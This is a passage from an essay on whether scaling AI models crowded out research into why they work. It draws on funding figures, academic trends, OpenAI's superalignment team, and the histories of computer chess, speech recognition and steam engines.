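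Evidence of the "slow death" itself is harder to find. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI published for its own models and found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Anthropic's loss was flat across its three Sonnet models, then dropped clearly in 2026. Neither curve should look like this if pretraining had run out of room for improvement. We can't tell from the curves how much of the change came from larger runs, better data or better methods, and OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, so its models may have improved more at code than at other text. According to Radar Digital's account of the METR analysis, the rise in capability scores sped up much less than the fall in loss. This again supports Hooker's point about prediction. Her essay is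 more convincing as a warning against judging models by their size than as a forecast that scaling will stop working.

### Savings without explanations

Even if clever methods replaced scaling, researchers could still not know why their models work. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 saved compute about two years before anyone properly explained the mistake it corrected. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues had overrated model size because of the way Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate during training. In 2024 Porian and colleagues found that the learning rate schedule had little to do with the mistake.

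As Gundlach and colleagues recount, later studies instead blamed the small size of the original models, a warm-up period of fixed length at the start of training, and the omission of embedding parameters. These are the numbers that a model uses to represent each token in its vocabulary, and they make up most of a very small model but almost none of a large one. Take two small transformers with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens:

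| | Smaller model | Larger model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding parameters | 6.4 million | 25.7 million | 4× |
| Other parameters | 0.4 million | 25.2 million | 64× |
| All parameters | 6.8 million | 50.9 million | 7.5× |

Suppose it is best to increase size and data equally, so the larger model needs 7.5 times the data. A researcher who leaves out the embeddings when measuring size will see a 64-fold increase in size with only 7.5 times the data. Fitting a curve to such results makes it seem that most extra compute should go into size, as Kaplan and colleagues recommended.

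## Where money, computing power and people go

A company that learns to train models more cheaply can fund its efficiency research from the savings. Research into why models work rarely pays for itself so directly, so it depends more on what donors, governments, investors and AI companies choose to spend on it. Budgets are therefore a sensible place to check whether scaling has crowded it out.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts planned capital spending at $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. In January the four companies' plans totalled a little over $640 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

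### The largest funds for explaining models

The biggest identifiable fund on the other side belongs to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a philanthropic organization. It pays for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), and only part of that is research into why models work. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organization that works on the theory of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and on careful experiments. A further $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

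Investors have also put money into interpretability. Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced a large funding round at a $1.25 billion valuation in February 2026 (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). Anthropic had taken part in an earlier $50 million round (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*).

Learning theory receives much less public money. In January 2020, the same month Kaplan and colleagues released their scaling laws, the US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science, invited proposals on the mathematical foundations of deep learning. Two teams won. According to EPFL's *Emmanuel Abbé part of team that wins deep-learning research award*, they split $10 million, but BigDATAwire reported that the Berkeley-led team alone received that amount.

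The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of other funders. The project's first 60 grants cover learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One went to the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works, engineers could more easily predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

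| Fund | Amount | Planned capital spending is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety commitments in 2026 | Over $1 billion | Up to 740 |
| Goodfire, February 2026 round | $150 million | 4,900 |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | 20,000 |
| NSF and Simons, deep learning theory | $10 million or $20 million | 74,000 or 37,000 |

### Why these ratios mislead

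Large data centres are mostly used to store files, run other companies' software and answer users' questions, not for research. Amazon would need many of its data centres even if nobody ever trained a larger model. A theorist mainly needs a salary, and would not learn proportionally more with a thousand times the budget.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the money for its explanatory project will pay for researchers, AI models that help with the reasoning, and processors to run small and medium-sized experiments, with "no large training runs". Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work turns out to need.

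Spending on research compute is a fairer comparison with safety funding than capital spending is. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and the rest on serving users. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety that year, so the $5 billion was about 30 times as much. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four big companies' capital spending in 2024 was about $250 billion, or about 1,500 times Coefficient Giving's commitment.

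The lower ratio is still rough because it compares one company with one donor, and OpenAI's $5 billion includes its own work on safety and interpretability. But serving customers can't explain the whole gap, since most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to developing models.

The difference is much smaller for a typical conference paper. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the hardware reported in NeurIPS 2021 papers. Teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics, while some of the others had about the same as a university laboratory.

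Between 2024 and 2026, the four companies' capital spending roughly tripled, while Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments rose sixfold, from $168 million to $351 million and then to more than $1 billion. On these numbers, the funding gap narrowed in relative terms during the most expensive years of scaling. The comparison needs some caution because the companies' figures are for single years, while a commitment can cover several. For example, Coefficient Giving's recent grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, is for two years.

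Higher pay probably absorbs some of the new money. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so they can compete for top talent. Resolution pays well above usual university and nonprofit salaries but won't match the equity that leading AI companies can offer. If grants grew sixfold while the cost of each researcher doubled, they would pay for three times as many people. That would still be a large gain, but half of the total would go toward the higher pay needed to compete with AI companies.

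Money may not be the main shortage for the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, which reports more promising projects than people to work on them and says its own staff time limits its growth. Money may be scarcer for academics applying to the Alignment Project, which received more than 800 applications and funded 60, though some of the rejected proposals may have been weak. The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* later announced that a similar programme was unlikely that year, while promising other academic grants.

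### Donations that depend on AI wealth

Coefficient Giving says it increased its AI safety funding partly because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, the spread of coding agents and the unprecedented growth of AI companies' revenue, which persuaded its staff that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years. This is better evidence of crowding in than two budgets rising together, because the donor itself gives AI progress as a reason for spending more. However, the evidence is about safety funding, and a donor in a hurry may prefer projects with quick results to a theory that takes fifteen years.

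Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic went public in November 2026. His projection covers giving to all causes, and nobody knows how much would go to AI research.

Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies comes to depend on what those companies are worth. The day before Quiroz-Gutierrez's article appeared, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors were worried about spending on AI. A longer fall would probably shrink the fortunes that donors draw on. An end to the scaling boom could then leave less money for understanding models, whereas we would expect more if scaling simply crowded out that work.

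AI companies also pay for outside research directly. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, about a fifth of the project's first funding round. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project. These are small sums for such companies, but OpenAI's contribution alone is at least a third of what NSF and Simons gave to their two deep learning theory teams.

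Some of the money for theory comes from people who are neither worried about AI nor rich because of it. In 2025 the Simons Foundation started a four-year collaboration on the physics of learning, which Ganguli directs. Papageorgiou's *EPFL joins global Simons quest to unlock the science behind AI* says that AI tools have entered daily life, "yet we still fundamentally don't understand what they're doing under the hood". NSF also has a newer programme that funds work on the mathematical foundations of AI, with awards of $500,000 to $1.5 million, according to a listing on Grantable. Here, too, the success of large models is part of the argument for funding theory.

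### Universities and the largest models

Besiroglu and colleagues published the best-known measurements of how academia's share of large-scale machine learning fell as training became more expensive. From about 650 notable models, they examined the quarter that used the most compute for their time. University laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers produced about 81%. That year, companies alone released 16 of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters, and universities alone released one.

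Later figures show a similar pattern. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from about 60% the year before. These figures cover notable models of every size, so they are not a direct continuation of the earlier series.

Academics have also retreated from writing about large-scale work. Besiroglu and colleagues counted words such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021, covering the 25 largest areas of machine learning. A 10% increase in these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams, and a 2.76% fall in language modelling.

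This evidence is weaker than it looks for two reasons. Academics' share of a topic can fall because companies have started publishing on it, or because professors have found co-authors in industry, even if no academic has left it. The word list is also broad, including "memory", "latency", "footprint" and "expensive", which would also appear in papers on making models smaller and cheaper. Some of the apparent growth in compute-intensive research could therefore be efficiency research.

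### Explaining company models

Academics who can't train the largest models might turn to explanatory work, which needs less compute, or they might build on models that companies have released. They can do both at once by studying how a released model works. For example, Google released BERT in 2018, and the study of what it has learned and how it works became known as "BERTology".

Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT or its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, and that their share of the conference's papers doubled from 1.4% to 2.8%. This confirms the move toward company models, but it doesn't show how much of the work was explanatory, because the count combines papers that investigated BERT with papers that modified it to make a new model.

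Some evidence suggests that universities remain strong in related subjects. ETO, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counted articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024. Eight of the ten organizations with the most articles were universities or public research institutes. Carnegie Mellon had 646 articles, and Microsoft had 326. Academic institutions also held eight of the top ten places when ETO counted only highly cited articles.

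We would expect this if scarce compute pushed academics toward questions that need less of it, but also if universities had always published most of the research on these questions, which seems quite likely. ETO's definition of safety is also very broad. American organizations contributed to 11,829 of the articles, or 21%, which implies a total of about 56,000, whereas the classification of papers at three leading conferences found only 2,328 over a slightly longer period.

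Academics who rely on company models can study only what the companies let them see. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, about 81% of purely academic teams released their code. Besiroglu and colleagues' statistical model implies a rate of about 49% for teams entirely from industry. The sample is small, and code matters less than access to the trained model, but researchers can't trace a model's internal parts through a chat website alone. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend publicly funded compute for academics to use on neglected subjects, including interpretability.

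Academics can still train quite capable models if they are patient. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that four graphics processors could train a copy of a billion-parameter language model in 18 days, compared with the three days its original developers needed with 64 processors. A model of that size is enough for many experiments in learning theory, such as testing whether µP works for the reason its inventors gave, but not for finding out why a much larger model behaves differently.

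### Researchers who leave for industry

The share of new AI PhDs who take jobs in industry has risen sharply. In North America, it went from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, according to *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023). Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* put industry's share at 41% in 2011 and 71% in 2022, while academia's share fell from 42% to 20%.

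Nearly all of this rise happened before companies began racing to train ever larger language models. The industry share was already close to 70% in the year Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, and it barely changed in the next two years. As with the narrowing of research topics, deep learning in general is a more likely cause, because it made AI researchers much more valuable to companies.

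Researchers who join companies can still study why models work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have two of the best-known interpretability teams, and a new PhD who joins one of them is counted as moving into industry, just like one who goes to train larger models. Whether she continues this work depends on her employer's priorities, which may change, as they recently did at both companies.

Some people also move out of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of both companies. Coefficient Giving now has a programme called Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to start ambitious AI safety projects, and its staff think that many employees of leading AI companies could achieve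 more that way. Researchers with experience of large models can therefore return to explanatory work, but these examples don't show how many do.

### How companies divide their own effort

Outsiders can see what AI companies publish more easily than how they divide their staff and compute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a January blog post, used a language model to sort research output by title into safety, capabilities and other work. It covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind since 2023. The share of safety work had been rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind, but had clearly fallen at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety.

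The post suggests that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as ever, while the people who build its products now publish more. The numbers are also small. OpenAI averaged about six posts a year, so if one more of those six were about safety, the share would rise by around 17 percentage points. A short blog post counts as much as a long research project, and DeepMind's list of papers includes minor work that the other two companies might never put on their blogs. As with the conference papers, counting safety work is also a poor way to measure work on understanding, because a paper on why large networks learn so well might count as "other".

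In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's work was to include automated interpretability, which uses software to search a model's internal parts for signs of trouble. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors and that the team never received anything close to 20%.

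OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute was less generous than it sounded, because it covered only the compute the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of it. OpenAI also did not make clear how it would spread the 20% over the four years, so it was hard for outsiders to check whether it was keeping the promise.

This is the closest any of these cases comes to a direct transfer from understanding to scaling. OpenAI had promised the compute to a team whose work included interpretability, but people close to the team said OpenAI used it for other things. Leike blamed products, which might mean serving customers as much as training larger models. Interpretability was also only part of the team's plan, which focused on alignment.

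The other figures show unequal growth. None of the grants or investments above involved a funder cutting research on understanding to pay for bigger models. The NSF–Simons programme for deep learning theory has closed, but both organizations have since funded related work. A company could still have moved money from understanding to scaling without outsiders noticing, because its published accounts don't separate the processors used for interpretability from those used for training. Finding out would require yearly figures for the compute and staff each laboratory gave to interpretability, and a record of where they went when it reduced either one.

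## Computer chess and speech recognition

Outsiders can't yet tell whether AI companies have moved people from explaining models to enlarging them. The older cases of computer chess and speech recognition are easier to judge because we know how they ended. In both fields, programs that relied on heavy computation beat programs built on knowledge of how people think or speak. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* draws on both cases. Critics in both fields said at the time that this success was holding something back.

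The loss people had in mind was sometimes a delayed method and sometimes a delayed explanation. A delayed method is a better way of doing a task, such as a stronger chess program, that people find later than they could have. A delayed explanation is an account of why something works, such as how grandmasters choose their moves, that arrives later than it could have. Either can happen without the other. The three historical tests apply to both: whether a rival approach existed, whether it lost support because brute force succeeded, and whether it could have succeeded earlier.

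### Shannon's two strategies

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities and a 40-move game about 10¹²⁰. No computer can search that many, so it has to stop early and score the positions it has reached, for example by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and 1 for a pawn.

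The computer then works backward, assuming that each side will choose its best move. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves. These moves lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6 for White after Black's best replies, so White should play the first.

Shannon's type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. He expected it to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes at a millionth of a second each. His type B program examines only promising moves and follows checks, captures and other forcing moves until the position settles down. This is closer to what people do. Shannon cited the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess masters to think aloud. One master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

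The historian Nathan Ensmenger says in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that Shannon clearly favoured imitating people. Shannon did prefer selective search, but he also wrote that a program's strategy should suit the computer, which calculates quickly and accurately but is poor at recognizing things. He therefore thought a program should rely more on brute calculation than a person does.

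### The success of full-width search

Searching every move became more practical thanks to a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. In Shannon's example, White already has a move worth +1. Once the computer finds a reply to White's second move that scores −7, it can skip the other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. The shortcut never changes the final choice. With $W$ moves in each position and a search $D$ half-moves deep (a half-move is one move by one side), Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the smallest number of final positions that the computer has to score as

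$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

The brackets round $D/2$ up in the first term and down in the second. With 35 moves per position and three moves by each side, the number falls from 1.8 billion to about 86,000. This is the best case, in which the computer always tries the best move first.

Full-width search seems to have prevailed a few years after the late 1960s, the date some accounts give. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, Northwestern University's program Chess won the North American computer championships of 1970, 1971 and 1972 using selective search. By then its code was a mess, and its programmers, David Slate and Larry Atkin, had grown dissatisfied with how it picked plausible moves. They rewrote it in 1973 to search every move, and it won again that year.

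Selective programs continued to compete after that. One of them, Chaos, beat the new version of Chess at the 1974 world computer championship. In 1980 Chaos tied for first place with Belle, which had special hardware for faster search, but lost the playoff badly. Marsland, who had worked on a selective program himself, considered that loss perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge.

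In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the match's longer searches. In three minutes it could search every line about 12 half-moves deep, and it followed forcing lines much further. Its evaluation function, which scored positions, included more than 8,000 features, and the team spent most of its time on this function after losing to Kasparov in 1996. Deep Blue therefore contained much chess knowledge without explaining how a grandmaster thinks.

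### Racing fruit flies

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly from which geneticists learned so much about heredity. A month after Deep Blue's victory, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained in *AI as Sport* (1997) that researchers had wasted the chance to learn from chess. He compared computer chess to a genetics in which scientists had bred fruit flies for racing since 1910. "We would have some science," he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

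According to McCarthy, early chess programs could discard unpromising moves without examining them, and one Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position. Programmers dropped both abilities when faster computers made them unnecessary. They had never taught programs to analyse the two sides of the board separately and then combine the results, as people do. McCarthy expected harder problems to require all three abilities.

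People who built chess programs had similar complaints. In *Perspectives on Falling from Grace*, Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989) criticized "engineering passing as science" and effort spent on short-term gains, though they also saw signs of recovery. In a panel statement published in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), Schaeffer said that because faster programs won more games, researchers would speed up a component by 10% and neglect long-term projects such as programs that learn. Benchmarks today can also lead researchers to favor short-term gains over long-term work.

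Ensmenger goes further, arguing that success at chess tournaments distracted researchers from more productive kinds of AI. He explains convincingly that chess attracted researchers because it had ratings, tournaments, a large literature and a search algorithm that improved with every new computer. But he supports the claim about distraction mainly with the judgments of critics, and counts of researchers or grants would be better evidence.

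### What happened to the study of human chess

If competition displaced the study of thought, psychologists should have lost interest in chess players. Charness (1992), in *The impact of chess research on cognitive science*, searched a psychology database for journal articles mainly about chess and found between one and six a year from 1972 to 1990, with an average of 3.5. The average doesn't show whether research was growing or shrinking, but there was little of it throughout the period.

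This small field became more influential. By 1989 other researchers had cited de Groot's book about 250 times and a 1973 article by William Chase and Herbert Simon about 350 times, mostly a decade or more after publication. De Groot had found that grandmasters did not look further ahead than club players but were much better at remembering a position after seeing it for a few seconds. Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with pieces placed at random, and the experts' advantage disappeared. This suggested that experts rely on thousands of familiar patterns instead of an exceptional memory. Their article appeared the same year Slate and Atkin gave up selective search.

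Strong programs have since helped psychologists. In *Computers and chess masters* (2024), Bilalić, Graf and Vaci used chess programs to judge more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players. They found that the quality of play had improved fairly steadily over four decades. Nobody could have checked so many moves against a reliable standard before programs became stronger than any person, so this is a clear case of capability crowding in understanding.

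The complaint is fairer if limited to AI researchers who wanted programs to play like people. Robert Levinson, who chaired the 1991 panel, said that full-width search had been so successful that "little else has been tried". But funders' attitudes also mattered. McCarthy recalled explaining to a manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, how a student's chess program could help computers recognize complex patterns. The manager asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support. This was the 1970s, long before a computer could beat the world champion, and the manager seems to have been embarrassed by chess itself.

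Programs modelled on human thought probably could not have become strong much earlier. Levinson acknowledged that AI methods based on chess knowledge had done poorly because applying the knowledge took too much computation. His own alternative, Morph, learned patterns from its games and looked only one half-move ahead, but it had been running for just three months. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue and its predecessor Deep Thought, reported that chess experts' changes to Deep Thought's evaluation function had sometimes made the program play worse. Schaeffer himself predicted on the panel that conventional methods would not be able to beat the human champion in a match for a long time, but Deep Blue did so six years later.

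McCarthy was partly right about what a better method would look like. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as the best conventional program and still beat it. It used a neural network to choose promising moves, which is a form of selective search. But it learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself, using thousands of specialized processors that nobody had in the 1970s. McCarthy had also thought that a strong program for the board game Go would have to divide the board into parts. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated a leading professional in 2016, although nobody had programmed it to divide the board.

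Chess therefore provides little evidence that brute force delayed other methods, and Chase and Simon's work is evidence against a delay in explaining human skill. There is also little sign that brute force delayed explanations of the programs. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published a mathematical analysis of alpha-beta pruning in 1975. A few years later, Dana Nau showed that searching deeper leads to worse decisions in some simple games, which led people to ask why deeper search helps in chess. Schaeffer still complained in 1991 that nobody understood how search and chess knowledge interact to produce errors. But in *A Gamut of Games* (2001), he credited the success of game programs to a better understanding of the problems as well as to better algorithms and hardware.

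### Pierce's attack and DARPA's programme

In 1969, when speech recognition had achieved little, John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, published a letter called *Whither Speech Recognition?* He wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building one device after another without learning much from any of them. He also thought that recognizing ordinary speech would require something close to a native speaker's knowledge of the language. Bell Labs largely stopped working on recognition for several years. Pierce's demand for better science reduced the amount of engineering, which is the reverse of capability work crowding out understanding.

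DARPA was more hopeful, and between 1971 and 1976 it spent about $15 million on systems meant to understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Several teams built separate modules for sounds, words, grammar and meaning, which exchanged possible interpretations of what the speaker had said. HARPY, developed by Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy at Carnegie Mellon University, was simpler. It combined the pronunciations of 1,011 words and a restricted grammar into one network of about 15,000 states, in which every path was a permitted sentence. HARPY compared the paths with the recording piece by piece, keeping only the most promising ones.

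HARPY understood about 95% of its test sentences. A system from the engineering company BBN understood about 44%, but its grammar allowed many more sentences. The result favoured efficient search, though HARPY also relied on linguistic knowledge, because people had written its pronunciations and grammar by hand. HARPY also borrowed ideas from Dragon, an earlier statistical system that James Baker had built at Carnegie Mellon.

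### Hidden Markov models

The more decisive break with linguistics came at IBM, where Frederick Jelinek led a speech group from 1972. Jelinek was an information theorist, and he treated recognition as a problem of working out which words had most likely produced a noisy signal. If $A$ is the recording and $W$ a possible sequence of words, the computer looks for the $W$ that maximizes

$$P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

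The first factor is the probability of the sound given the words. IBM estimated it with a hidden Markov model, which represents a word as a series of states that the computer can't observe directly. The second factor is the probability of the words themselves, which IBM estimated by counting how often words followed one another in large collections of text.

Suppose the computer cuts a recording into three short slices, labels them "hiss, hiss, hum", and has to decide whether the speaker said "sew" or "owe". The model of "sew" has an S state followed by an O state. In this made-up example, S produces a hiss 90% of the time and O 20% of the time. After each slice in S, there is a 50% chance of staying in S and a 50% chance of moving to O, which then lasts until the end of the word.

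1. If the states were S, S, O, the probability of the recording is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.162.
2. If they were S, O, O, it is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.072. The word has to start with S and end with O, so these are the only possibilities, and the total for "sew" is 0.234.
3. "Owe" has only the O state, so its probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032.
4. "Sew" fits the sound about seven times better. But if "owe" is ten times as common after "how much do I", its score rises to 0.32 against 0.234, and the computer chooses "owe".

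Engineers can calculate the probabilities from transcribed recordings instead of setting them by hand. They start with rough guesses and use them to estimate which state produced each slice of a recording. They then use those estimates to improve the probabilities, and repeat both steps until the probabilities barely change. More recordings usually make the model more accurate.

The model worked even though it relied on assumptions that everyone knew were false, such as that the sound of a slice depends only on the current state. By the mid-1980s IBM had a dictation system with a 20,000-word vocabulary, though users had to pause between words. Jelinek reportedly joked that the system got better whenever he fired a linguist.

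Recognizers based on hand-written rules about speech sounds were serious rivals to statistical ones, and they lost support partly because they worked less well. They probably could not have won earlier, since they had been tried in DARPA's programme and no later system of that kind matched the statistical ones. Speech scientists may have lost some funding and students, but Pierce's complaint shows that recognition research was producing little science even before statistical methods took over.

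### The case for higher error rates

By the 1990s hidden Markov models had become the established method. DARPA was funding speech recognition again, and teams regularly tested their systems on the same recordings and compared word error rates. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. A system that gets all ten words of a sentence wrong and adds three more has an error rate of 130%.

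*Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (Bourlard, 1995) argued that insisting on lower error rates suppressed innovation. Researchers had tuned the leading systems for years, so almost any sufficiently new idea would make them worse at first. The paper compared this to a local minimum, like a valley where you have to climb a hill to reach a deeper valley. It gave examples of work that eventually improved recognition after first raising the error rate, in one case to 130%.

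A longer version by Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996), under the same title, became the best-known statement of the argument. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines still had room to improve, often making more than ten times as many errors as people did, even on clearly recorded speech read aloud.

One of the alternatives used a neural network inside a hidden Markov model. The network estimates the probability of each state $q$ from a slice of sound $x$, whereas the Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

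$$\frac{p(x \mid q)}{p(x)} = \frac{P(q \mid x)}{P(q)}$$

If the network gives a slice of audio a 60% chance of being an S, and S makes up 5% of speech, that slice is 12 times as likely to occur when the sound is an S as it is in speech overall. The older systems instead modeled the sounds of each state with a mixture of bell curves.

This rival had less support than the standard method in the 1990s, but its advocates still had a place in the field. The 1996 paper ran to 27 pages in *Speech Communication*, which also published *Comments on 'Towards increasing speech recognition error rates'* by Jim Flanagan, a leading speech researcher from Bell Labs. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, which Morgan, Ellis and colleagues presented at one of DARPA's own workshops, described a hybrid system for transcribing news broadcasts. The team was already investigating how network size interacts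 with the amount of training data.

The hybrid approach won about fifteen years after the 1996 paper. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft reported that a network with seven hidden layers cut the word error rate on a set of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. They trained it on 309 hours of speech from Switchboard, a collection of calls recorded in the early 1990s. The data and the basic design therefore already existed when Bourlard and colleagues were writing.

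Computing power was a bigger obstacle. At 100 slices a second, 309 hours gives about 111 million slices. The network had about 45 million parameters, so at six operations per parameter for each slice, one pass through the data would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. Ensmenger puts the speed of Deep Blue's general-purpose processors at 11.38 billion operations a second, which made Deep Blue one of the 300 fastest computers in the world. At that speed, one pass would have taken about a month, and training requires several passes. Researchers in 1996 also knew less about how to train networks with many layers.

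A smaller network might still have shown some benefit earlier, and more patient funders might have brought the change forward by several years. Speech recognition is thus a plausible case of a delayed method, though slow computers probably caused much of the delay. The 1996 argument also covered more than neural networks. In *Towards Subband-Based Speech Recognition*, for example, Bourlard, Dupont and colleagues proposed splitting sound into frequency bands and running a separate recognizer on each. This did not become the standard design, so a field that had followed all their advice would also have spent time on ideas that were not widely adopted.

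This progress did not eventually produce an explanation of speech. Neural networks at first replaced only the part of the recognizer that scored sounds. Developers later removed the pronunciation dictionary as well and trained networks to convert sound directly into letters. A linguist could look up the sounds for "tomato" in the dictionary of a 1990s recognizer, but in many later systems she would have to search for them among millions of parameters.

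## Brute force and explanation in other sciences

Some industries are older than speech recognition and have had much longer to learn why their methods work. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before physicists had a theory of them, and BASF made ammonia for about sixty years before chemists could say what happened on the catalyst's surface. Biologists can now look up the probable shape of most proteins without knowing how those proteins fold. Drug companies went from testing a few compounds at a time to testing millions, yet got far fewer drugs for their money.

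### Steam engines and the theory of heat

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the outside air pushed the piston down. In 1765 James Watt realized that cooling and reheating the cylinder at every stroke wasted most of the steam. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which cut coal use by more than half.

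Neither man had a theory of how much work a given amount of heat could do. The French engineer Sadi Carnot proposed one in 1824, in a short book that praised the steam engine and complained that people understood very little of its theory. He argued that the best possible performance depends only on the two temperatures between which an engine works, whether it runs on steam, air or anything else. In modern form, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, the limit is

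$$\text{maximum efficiency} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

An engine with a boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C can turn at most 16% of its heat into work. With the boiler at 200 °C, the limit is 34%. This helps explain why engineers had been getting more work from their coal since they started using high-pressure steam, which is hotter. Carnot wrongly believed that heat was an indestructible fluid. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, repaired his theory around 1850, after James Joule had shown that work can turn into heat.

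LeCun gave the steam engine as one example of engineering that came before theory. Simon and colleagues use it too, and add that thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engines. The engine is a good example of crowding in, since Carnot gave engines as his reason for writing and there is no sign that they delayed him. People studied heat in Watt's day, notably Joseph Black at the University of Glasgow, but as far as we know, work on the engine took no students or money from him. Watt made instruments for the university and discussed his own experiments with Black.

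Still, the demand for a theory took a long time to produce one. Carnot's book appeared 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and physicists mostly ignored it until Émile Clapeyron restated its argument in 1834. Engineers worked without it in the meantime. From 1811, a monthly report in Cornwall compared how much water the local mine engines lifted per bushel of coal. The report was a benchmark in the modern sense, and the engines in it improved a great deal while few people were reading Carnot.

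### BASF's search for a catalyst

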